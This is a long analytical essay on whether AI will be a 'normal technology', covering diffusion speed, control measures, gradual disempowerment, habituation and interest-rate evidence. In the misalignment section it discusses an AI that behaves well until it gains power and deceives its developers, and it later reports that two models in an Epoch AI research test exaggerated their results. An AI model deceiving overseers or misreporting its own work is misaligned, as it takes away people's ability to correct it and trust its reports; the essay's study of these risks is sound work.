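GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is very weak evidence that it could do a lawyer's job, because the exam rewards memorised knowledge. Sorting legal requests by subject is easy to test because there are right answers. Automating the preparation of court filings would change the profession far more, but performance on that task is hard to test because good lawyers disagree about strategy. They believe that, in general, the tasks that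 are easiest to measure are the least like professional work.

Forecasts can have the same weakness. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 95 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather developers built a product and tested it with professionals. Researchers who have done this have generally found a modest benefit, with AI helping workers more than replacing them, although many copywriters and translators have lost their jobs.

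The thesis predicts slow effects even if models improve quickly, so its authors found it strange that readers warmed to their view after GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. They added in AI as Normal Technology that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't turn anyone against their view either. This is consistent, but it means that news about model capabilities, the most common kind of AI news, can never count against the thesis. One commenter on AI as Normal Technology asked what would refute the thesis if slow and fast diffusion, and small and large harms, could all pass as normal.

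In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They call the adoption rate of new applications a key measure, and wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even without regulation. None of these tests sets a figure for economic growth or job losses, which would be the natural test of a thesis about economic effects.

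### Why they expect people to keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but have become vastly more powerful through their tools. They see AI as another tool, so they compare AI acting alone with people using AI. They think AI alone will far outperform people using AI in only a few tasks, such as chess, where the speed of calculation is decisive.

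The blogger Scott Alexander objected to this. He is a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself and soon far exceeds human abilities. He argued that humans evolved on the savanna, where nothing rewarded accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are anywhere near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had ignored their point that trained forecasters with fairly simple software can extract almost everything useful from the available data. Neither side can settle this by argument, because the answer depends on how much of an election is truly unpredictable.

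"AI as Normal Technology" lists many ways to control AI besides giving it good values or having a person approve every decision. Companies can audit a system before release, monitor it afterwards, install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong, and give it access only to what it needs for its task. The paper predicts that a growing share of jobs will consist of telling AI what to do and supervising it, much as factory work came to include monitoring machines.

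They also expect the market to help, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was careful and came to lead the industry, while Cruise and Uber were less careful and gave up. They admit that this did not happen with social media, where it was hard to trace harms to the product and regulators were slow. The German-speaking reader asked, fairly it seems, whether social media shouldn't be the main comparison, since many harms from AI will be diffuse, delayed or even profitable for the seller. The essay allows only that some uses of AI will resemble transport and others social media.

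Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative danger. In this scenario, an advanced AI acts against its developers' intentions with disastrous results. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either going to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the question. They hope research can likewise resolve the uncertainty about misalignment.

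In one thought experiment, an AI seizes the world's resources to make paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that if a robot broke traffic laws or tried to steal when sent to fetch paperclips quickly, its owners would shut it down long before trusting it with more power. This argument works well against an AI that crudely misunderstands its instructions, but is weaker against one that behaves well until it has power, because it would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI to catch it. Their analysis excludes military AI, and people might also lose control gradually, without any system deceiving them.

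### Resilience instead of restriction

Because Narayanan and Kapoor are unsure of their forecast, they want policies that would help even if it is wrong. They don't trust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, since there are no similar past cases or precise models to base them on. They recommend resilience, the capacity to keep working through a shock. Governments could protect the free press and whistleblowers, hire more technical experts, build early-warning systems and require companies to report AI failures. They hope people who fear superintelligence would support these policies too.

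"AI as Normal Technology" also favours some measures, such as the open release of models, that would help if AI is a normal technology but would make a superintelligence harder to control. It recommends that governments proceed cautiously with these measures and be ready to change course.

"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models (those anyone can download). It argues that the knowledge needed to build powerful models is already widespread, and that enforcement would have to become more draconian as training gets cheaper. It also argues that if a few companies supplied everyone, a flaw in one model would affect a great many users.

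Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's economics but not their views on safety, and argued that cyberattacks and biological weapons could justify extraordinary regulation. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). They concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so they base their reassurance about misuse on the balance between attack and defence. Automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and the tools became a mainstay of defence even though anyone could get them. But schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a smooth transition. They think restrictions could gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are only that far behind the best closed ones.

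They also complain that the American government has taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. So they reject the first premise of the charge of complacency but accept much of the second, that society is doing too little. Gradualists are asked to show that the same preparations are useful whether change is fast or slow. The list of shared policies does this only partly, because the open release of models is good preparation for one future but bad for the other.

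Resilience also depends on institutions. Another reader of "AI as Normal Technology", writing from Argentina, pointed out that much of the world lacks capable regulators, working courts and spare capacity, and that the thesis is reassuring only to the extent that people's governments can cope.

### Objections about speed

The most common objection is that software spreads much faster than electricity did. Nobody had to lay cables or rebuild a factory before using ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but this doesn't show how many of them use it, for how long or for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users used one on any given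 day. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024.

Narayanan and Kapoor at first dismissed the feeling that AI is arriving faster than earlier technologies as a cognitive bias, but later decided they had been wrong. People got the internet in stages, as computers became cheaper and connections faster. Now each new AI capability reaches everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion slightly faster, but has made it feel dramatically faster.

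In a comment on AI as Normal Technology, a reader who agreed with much of this objected that the annual revenue of AI companies has grown about as fast as any on record. Revenue is better evidence than user numbers, since people rarely keep paying for something they don't use. But it doesn't show that customers have reorganised their work, which was the slow part of electrification.

A second difficulty is that AI might do some of the work of diffusion itself. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around it, an AI agent may be able to connect old software to new, write training material, or learn a firm's unwritten practices from its emails. In reply, Narayanan and Kapoor stress obstacles that better technology can't remove. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the drawbacks. In law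 and in scientific research, they expect competitors to use AI against one another, so everyone works faster without society gaining much.

This seems right where the obstacle is a law, a veto or a rivalry, but less convincing where it is a shortage of skilled labour. OpenAI sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its models, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as evidence of how much work adoption takes. If AI could do those engineers' jobs, adoption would take much less work.

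The most important objection to the case for gradual change is that AI companies don't need to persuade hospitals or law firms to adopt AI in order to speed up their own research. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, argues that AI is already good enough to automate a major part of AI development, since engineers increasingly use it to write code, write tests and check the results. It can also complete much longer tasks than it could a few years ago.

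Narayanan and Kapoor say that recursive self-improvement is not central to their disagreement with Alexander. They expect automation in AI research to keep increasing gradually, and they think the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the models, so better technical design cannot remove them. Yet in a note to the guide on AI as Normal Technology, they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI companies achieve self-improvement, which is hard to reconcile with saying it is not central. Their point about attackers suggests why self-improvement matters. A company with AI far ahead of everyone else's could have great power over the security of the world's software while most offices went on working as before.

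### A dispute about how to read history

oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Steam power and electricity also arrived gradually, and one can believe in slow beginnings without believing that the whole process will resemble theirs. So people can agree about how fast AI is spreading now and still disagree about which past it resembles.

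Fisher and Severini (2025) found that much of the wider debate is like this in *Making AI Inevitable*, written in January 2025, a few months before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They concluded that "transformationalists", who believe AGI is on the way and will transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it, disagree less about technology than about how technology and history work. They identify three underlying questions: whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether progress will accelerate, hold steady or stall.

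Their best example is a long quarrel between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil believes that each technology eventually levels off, but that new ones keep taking over, so that progress as a whole is exponential. Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, believes that the whole curve will level off too. A standard S-curve has the formula

L / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

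where t is time, L the ceiling, r the growth rate and m the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the curve is almost the same as the pure exponential L × e^(r(t − m)). Early data therefore say very little about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

Both kinds of curve have produced bad forecasts. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and predicted that it would level off at about 72 per cent, but American use is now about 92 per cent. A century earlier, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The curve that Roodman fitted to the history of economic growth, on which Karnofsky relied, is open to the same doubt.

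Fisher and Severini place the heavier burden of proof on the transformationalists, who have to defend a claim about each of the three questions. That is fair to someone who calls AGI inevitable, but less fair to someone who thinks a one-in-ten chance of it is worth preparing for. Gradualists also have to choose which past technologies to compare AI with. Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on electricity, computers and the internet, and openly assume that AI is similar enough for the same patterns to apply unless specific evidence shows otherwise. Fisher and Severini doubt that evidence can resolve the debate. They may be right over a century, but some of the claims about the next few years can already be compared with events.

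### The evidence from 2026

The economy has behaved much as gradualists expected. In May 2026, growth was ordinary and unemployment was low, as Thompson described, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. In October, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that call centres employed 5.3 per cent fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. That is a decline of only about 2 per cent a year in one of the most exposed occupations.

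Self-driving cars fit the thesis closely, because a regulator limited how fast they could spread even though they appeared safer on average than human drivers. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), Waymo's cars gave more than half a million rides a week and, by the company's own analysis, were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That same month, California barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide.

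As Muehlhauser's example of 1810 suggests, such figures can't rule out a later acceleration. They are strong evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by now, but much weaker evidence against the view that the economy will change only after AI research has sped up.

AI capabilities kept advancing in 2026, contrary to expectations of a plateau. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with the help of AI, followed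 in November. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected AI to far surpass people at few real intellectual tasks, and research mathematics now looks like one of them.

But the speed limits that "AI as Normal Technology" describes apply least in mathematics. A computer can check a proof, a failed attempt harms nobody, and a theorem's truth doesn't depend on organisations changing their habits. In these respects, mathematics resembles AlphaZero's chess more than self-driving cars. A defender of the thesis can accept all these proofs and still expect hospitals to change slowly.

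AI research falls somewhere in between. Experiments run on computers and many results are measurable, but experiments cost money and it takes judgement to know which ideas are worth trying. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both exaggerated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results are not directly comparable.

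*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, gives similar evidence from two case studies. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars for computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Three research problems are a small sample, and the models are improving quickly. Still, in all three cases the agents failed at producing good new ideas, not at the programming that Clark emphasises.

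Google DeepMind has produced evidence for both sides. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and greater investment by the organisation. But on 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) traces the remarks to the Financial Times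 and adds that he also credited it with improving the lab's position against its competitors.

The two statements may be compatible, because a lab can release models more often without its capabilities rising faster. Economists cited by Fisher and Severini estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years as good ideas become harder to find, so AI could be contributing a lot while only keeping progress on its old trend. The October report is better evidence of whether progress has accelerated, because it compared the lab's progress with an earlier rate, whereas Kavukcuoglu was praising a company's products in an interview. But his remarks are more recent, and things may have changed since the report. The document Google published with Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's warning thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch, a forecasting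 service, put the chance that the company would report crossing one by late 2027 at about 30 per cent.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew a bolder conclusion from the mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. This forecast depends on AI research being enough like mathematics for the same methods to work, and the experiments so far give that only limited support. Even if Patel is right about expertise, Narayanan and Kapoor would say that AI could match the best surgeon some time before it changed what happens in most hospitals.

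The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. This is the cautious side of that debate, but it is still far from the normal technology view. The year 2040 is less than eighteen years after ChatGPT's release, and electricity took more than twice as long to show up clearly in the productivity figures. Erdil's forecast, like Patel's, would be a good reason to start preparing now.

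## Gradual disempowerment and getting used to AI

Slow change is reassuring mainly because it leaves time to notice mistakes and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of gradual change is reassuring for this reason, and so are their resilience policies, which depend on governments reading failure reports and acting on them. But Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if AI never made a sudden leap or schemed for power, because the slow change itself would weaken people's ability to correct it.

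### Why institutions serve people at all

People influence economies and governments deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have a less visible but more important influence because these systems depend on them. In the United States, wages have made up about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Businesses need customers with money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. It is easy to overlook how much this dependence protects people, because nobody has seen a modern society that could do without them.

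AI could remove the need for human involvement through a long series of sensible decisions. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers may act faster than a rival that waits for a manager to decide. A government may automate its defences because its neighbour has done so. A lonely person may find an AI companion more patient than any friend. None of them is trying to reduce human influence, and those who hold back may lose out to those who don't.

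The paper applies the same reasoning to culture and the state's use of force. Harmful ideologies have been limited because communities that followed them too far tended to fail. If AI systems could keep an ideology going by themselves, it could do more damage to people before it died out. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, and a population can revolt as a last resort, but automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both checks.

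Gradual disempowerment might look like success for a long time, with rising incomes, less crime and quicker public services. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people would have more wealth but a shrinking say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until some people could no longer afford necessities.

### A state that no longer lives on wages

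Taxes show the mechanism most clearly. Imagine a country that produces 100 units a year, of which 60 go to workers as wages and 40 to owners as profits. The government taxes both at 30 per cent, so it raises 30 units, 18 of them from wages. Now suppose AI triples output to 300 while total wages stay at 60. Nobody's pay falls and the government's revenue triples to 90 units, but it still gets only 18 from wages, so their share of its revenue falls from 60 to 20 per cent.

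The workers have lost bargaining power, though. A strike that halved their wages for a year would once have cost the government 30 per cent of its revenue, even if profits held up. Now it would cost 10 per cent. The government still has the same financial reason to educate people, because schooling that raised wages by a tenth would bring in 1.8 extra units in both cases. A government that cared only about money would keep paying for schooling until a data centre offered a better return or schooling stopped raising wages. People could therefore lose bargaining power well before the government lost its financial reason to educate them.

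Some governments already get most of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' work, such as oil. Political scientists call these rentier states. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied this idea to AI in a series of essays, part of which grew out of Laine's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. They argue that governments and companies will have little reason to invest in ordinary people once their money comes from AI. They call this problem the "intelligence curse", a term that Bregman has taken up, and suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of it in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

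The record of oil states is more mixed than the word "curse" suggests. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were very poor in the 1970s, each has had one ruler for most of the time since, and both later earned slightly over 8,000 dollars a head from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to whether rulers faced a credible threat of revolt, which gave them a reason to spend on welfare. Drago and Laine also cite research that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

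That finding gives established democracies some reason for calm. Drago and Laine reply that AI would be a stronger curse than oil, because it doesn't run out, it could replace the people who still work for an oil state, and it could help a government detect a revolt before it starts. These differences are plausible, but they also make oil states weaker evidence about AI. The comparison shows that a government can neglect people whose work it doesn't need, but not that most governments would.

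An elected government would presumably respond to falling wages by taxing AI companies and sending everyone a payment. Kulveit and colleagues call the result a shifted burden. The payment solves the economic problem, but citizens who once funded the state now depend on it, so the arrangement works only if the state stays honest. Meanwhile, the companies that pay most of the taxes can put pressure on the government and voters who might have restrained them, by lobbying and advertising as tobacco companies did for decades.

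### Whether ownership and law would be enough

Retired people live on savings and pensions without anyone needing their labour, and the law protects them. The researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, asks why this couldn't work for everybody. If wages disappeared, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI could skilfully invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax it at more than 50 per cent.

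Davidson accepts that most people might lose their influence to a small number of owners and officials. But he can't see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose theirs unless the AI were misaligned. Honest AI advisers would warn them, and a group that small should be able to reach an agreement. He guesses that disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

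This objection narrows the claim considerably, but it is little comfort to anyone who doesn't own much. A person with no shares and no bargaining power would be in a bad position whether an AI or a few dozen other people made the decisions.

Kulveit replied under Davidson's post that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Davidson answered that this is already true today. It is, but for now people who lose their savings can still work, whereas, as another reply pointed out, a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, made a similar point in an interview with Rob Wiblin. He imagined a small group of people who nominally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's, but who neither produce anything nor decide what happens in it. He doubted that their property rights would be secure, though he also said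 that keeping people alive would be very cheap and that the outcome was far from certain.

Both co-authors also cite kings, whose formal powers outlasted their real ones. Kulveit's example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs in the 13th century, when the king had a real say over the money. A commenter objected that kings hardly lost power quietly. The English executed Charles I and overthrew James II, the American colonies rebelled, and the French executed Louis XVI. The example shows that a legal title can survive long after the power behind it has gone. But the kings knew what they were losing and fought to keep it, which counts against the idea that power can be lost so gently that nobody resists.

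Davidson proposes a way to avoid dependence on yearly payments. A government could give everyone a sum from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns, so their income wouldn't need renewing in each budget. The scheme would still need a government willing to set it up and courts willing to defend it, and citizens could demand both most effectively while the state still needed their wages. If this is right, slow change is a reason to arrange such protections early.

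### Whether people would notice and resist

Davidson, by contrast, thinks there is reason to leave most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later. A sudden takeover might be over before anyone could respond, but gradual disempowerment would become easier to understand as it went on, and people would have better AI to help them deal with it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also expects people to respond, but much less calmly. He complains that the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the decline, so they show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same to threshing machines in the 1830s. AI has already provoked hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data and a strike by Hollywood writers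 who demanded rules on its use. The workers it threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause a social rupture before the technology arrives. He also expects results to vary by place, with the European Union perhaps better able to absorb job losses than the United States.

He is right that it is unrealistic to assume a passive public, but resistance doesn't always change the outcome, and he acknowledges that the effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also doesn't depend on nobody noticing. They ask what people could do once they had noticed, if any country that limited AI fell behind those that did not. The writers could pressure the studios because the studios still needed their scripts. The same strike would achieve much less against an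 employer that could replace all the strikers.

Davidson tried to make the best case against his own view, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his story, about twenty companies compete to build advanced AI, and people prefer systems that flatter them. They come to believe that handing control to AI is harmless or even admirable, because that belief excuses what they are already doing. A minority still pays for truthful AI, but everyone else takes its warnings as an insult. This would be interpretive denial in Cohen's sense. Davidson still thinks such a large cultural change is unlikely, partly because these changes often happen as older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer.

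To detect the problem early, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of national output that goes to AI rather than to labour or other capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. These figures would help a regulator more if they were compared with those of twenty years earlier than if they were compared only with the previous year's.

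### How wonders become routine

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, regards this kind of adjustment as good news. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the "takeoff" towards superintelligence had started and was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He observed that people were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph and soon wondered when it would write a beautiful novel, and he commented, "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes." He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expected enough new wealth to pay for policies that nobody could seriously consider before, and he trusted people to adapt to almost anything.

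He added that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. For example, if some measure of AI doubles every year and stands at 1 today, it stood at about 0.03 five years ago and will reach 32 in five years. The past five years added less than 1, and the next five will add 31. Someone who looks again five years later will see the same proportions. The feeling that progress has been manageable so far therefore recurs at every point on the curve, so it can't be used to predict whether the next stretch will be manageable too.

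Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, doubted that people had got used to AI. He writes about AI for a living, yet he had not found time to learn everything the newest models could do. In his view, busy people take a few easy benefits, ignore the rest and tell themselves they are used to it. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, suggested that Altman wanted to make radical change feel manageable. Altman has an interest in keeping the public calm, but he is right that people get used to radical change, and climate researchers have measured something similar.

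### What climate research has found

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore et al., 2019) examines how long unusual weather stays remarkable. It uses more than two billion tweets from the continental United States to count how often people in each county mentioned the weather each week. Unusual temperatures at first prompted people to mention the weather more, but this effect shrank in places that had recently had several years of similar temperatures. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier.

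A simple calculation shows what such a short memory does. If temperatures rise steadily by *w* degrees a year and people compare today with the average of the period from two to eight years ago, the middle of that period is five years back, so today seems too warm by

5 × *w*

degrees, however long the warming has lasted. At 0.03 degrees a year, a century of warming adds 3 degrees, but nobody ever feels more than 0.15 degrees out of the ordinary. Using detailed climate projections, Moore and colleagues similarly found that temperatures would not differ clearly from people's shifting idea of normal at any time this century.

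They also used software that rates the emotional tone of text to check whether people had stopped minding the extreme temperatures. The extremes still made tweets more negative, even where people no longer mentioned the weather much. "Extreme temperatures still make people miserable, but they stop talking about it," Moore said in Kerlin's *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather*. The researchers concluded that people had come to treat the extremes as normal without adapting to them.

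The way information is presented also affects how much change people see. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025), some participants saw a chart of a town's winter temperatures, which rose gradually over the years. Others saw whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated both sets of data with equally strong underlying trends. Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake data thought climate change had affected the town more, by about 0.4 standard deviations. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account, the lake group even thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen temperatures. Real data from lakes gave a similar result. Follow-up experiments with another 398 people suggested that yes-or-no data create an illusion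 of a sudden shift at the point where the lake mostly stops freezing.

Neither result shows that people who notice a change will do anything about it. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out that Moore and colleagues did not test whether the loss of interest affected beliefs about climate change, which depend heavily on politics. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* reports a survey of 1,605 people about the weather of 2022. Those who had lived through more record-hot days rated the days as slightly hotter compared with earlier years, by about 0.08 points on a five-point scale for every ten extra record days, but their belief in climate change did not differ detectably.

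### How much of this applies to AI

AI differs from the weather in ways that make it harder to ignore. Unlike a heatwave, a chatbot is something people choose to use, and they notice when it does something new. Much AI news is also yes-or-no, such as whether a model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Judging by Liu and colleagues' results, such news should impress people more than a slowly rising test score would.

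The changes that worry Kulveit and colleagues are more like the temperature chart. The share of tax revenue that comes from wages would fall by a percentage point or so a year, with no single event as noticeable as a winter when the lake doesn't freeze. A government could create a threshold, for example by announcing the first year in which it raised more from AI companies than from wages. That might get attention for a while, but people readily got used to AI passing the old milestones for AGI.

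If people judge AI against the last few years, as they do the weather, they will also be better at noticing that progress has sped up than at noticing how much has changed in total. In the temperature calculation, surprise depends only on the rate of change. Steady improvement in AI would keep producing the same mild surprise however far it went, but a sharp acceleration of the kind Clark expects from AI research would produce a larger one. Habituation is therefore a greater obstacle to noticing gradual disempowerment than to noticing an intelligence explosion. Researchers could test this directly by following the same people for several years, recording how remarkable they find each new AI ability, and asking separately whether they welcome it.

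People can stop remarking on a technology for two different reasons. Passengers stopped being afraid of lifts because lifts carried them safely thousands of times. Their calm was reasonable, since each safe ride was evidence about the next one. But people can also get used to something because it changed slowly, in small steps, and then their calm is not evidence that it is safe. The Daily Climate's *New study finds simple visuals can cut through climate change apathy* gives the usual name for this, "shifting baselines".

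It is easy to confuse getting used to AI with learning that it is safe, because the product keeps changing under the same name. Someone who has used a chatbot for three years without problems has good evidence about chatbots that answer questions. They have much less evidence about an agent that can spend their money, and almost none about a government that takes its advice from AI. If someone says they were once nervous about AI and got over it, it is fair to ask which version they mean, and whether they could go back if they turned out to be wrong. A family can cancel its chatbot subscription in a minute, but a country that has closed its teaching hospitals because AI diagnoses better would need a generation to train doctors again.

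## What bond yields say about investors' expectations

Most people lose nothing by getting used to AI, at least for now, but an investor who lends for thirty years at the wrong rate loses money. If the public is calm only because it isn't paying attention, people with a lot of money at stake should be behaving differently. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggested looking for this difference in long-term interest rates.

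People save so that they will have money when they need it more. They have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer in twenty years, and no reason if they expect to be dead. If many people save less for either reason, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract lenders, so interest rates should rise whether investors expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. Share prices are harder to interpret. Fear of extinction would lower them, while a boom would raise companies' future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount those profits.

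### The formula

The argument concerns the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns above inflation. In its simplest form,

real rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth) + yearly risk of death.

Impatience is how much people prefer having something now to having it a year later. Aversion to uneven consumption is how strongly they dislike being poor in one part of their lives and rich in another. Chow and colleagues set impatience at 1 per cent and the aversion at 1. If people expect growth of 2 per cent a year, the real interest rate is then 1 + 1 × 2 = 3 per cent. Expected growth of 10 per cent gives a rate of 11 per cent, and 30 per cent, their threshold for transformative AI, gives a rate of 31 per cent.

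Now suppose people see a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years. If the yearly risk *d* is constant, the chance of surviving the decade is e^(−10*d*) = 0.9, so *d* is about 1.05 per cent. This raises the real rate from 3 to about 4.05 per cent.

A small chance of fast growth has less effect than one might expect. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that growth will average 10 per cent a year for the next decade, and that otherwise it will be 2 per cent. Average expected growth is 2.8 per cent, which would give a real rate of 3.8 per cent. But savers care more about the future in which they are poorer, because an extra dollar is worth more to them there. With an aversion of 1, the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to consumption, and averaging that value over the two futures gives

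1% − (1/10) × ln(0.1 × e^(−1) + 0.9 × e^(−0.2)) ≈ 3.57%.

The rate rises by 0.57 points instead of 0.8. Even if the lucky future brought unlimited wealth, the rate would only reach 4.05 per cent, the same as with a 10 per cent chance of extinction, because in both cases the bond's repayment is worthless to its owner. This matters for the weaker version of the charge of complacency, which requires only a one-in-ten chance of very rapid change. A chance of that size over a decade would move the ten-year rate by about a point at most, and many other things can move it that much.

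Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI might arrive in any year and had a 15 per cent chance of causing extinction if it did. In this model, a 10 per cent chance of arrival by 2043 raised the thirty-year real interest rate by 0.5 percentage points, a 20 per cent chance by 1.1 points, and a 45 per cent chance by about 3. A 50 per cent chance by 2032 raised it by 6.5 points. The actual American rate was 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022, and had been below zero that March. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. If the people who expected it were right, they could make a great deal of money by betting against government bonds.

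*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version by the same economists, used professional forecasts from 89 countries and found that higher expected growth was associated with higher real interest rates. None of those forecasters expected growth near 30 per cent, so extending the finding from ordinary booms to transformative AI still depends on the theory.

### Yields in late 2026

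The American government sells bonds, known as TIPS, whose principal rises with consumer prices. Their yield is the most direct measure of the real interest rate. The ten-year yield was 2.95 per cent on 3 December 2026, according to *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026). Thirty-year TIPS sold at a yield of 2.973 per cent in August, which *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (TipsWatch, 2026) called the highest since the Treasury resumed selling them in 2010.

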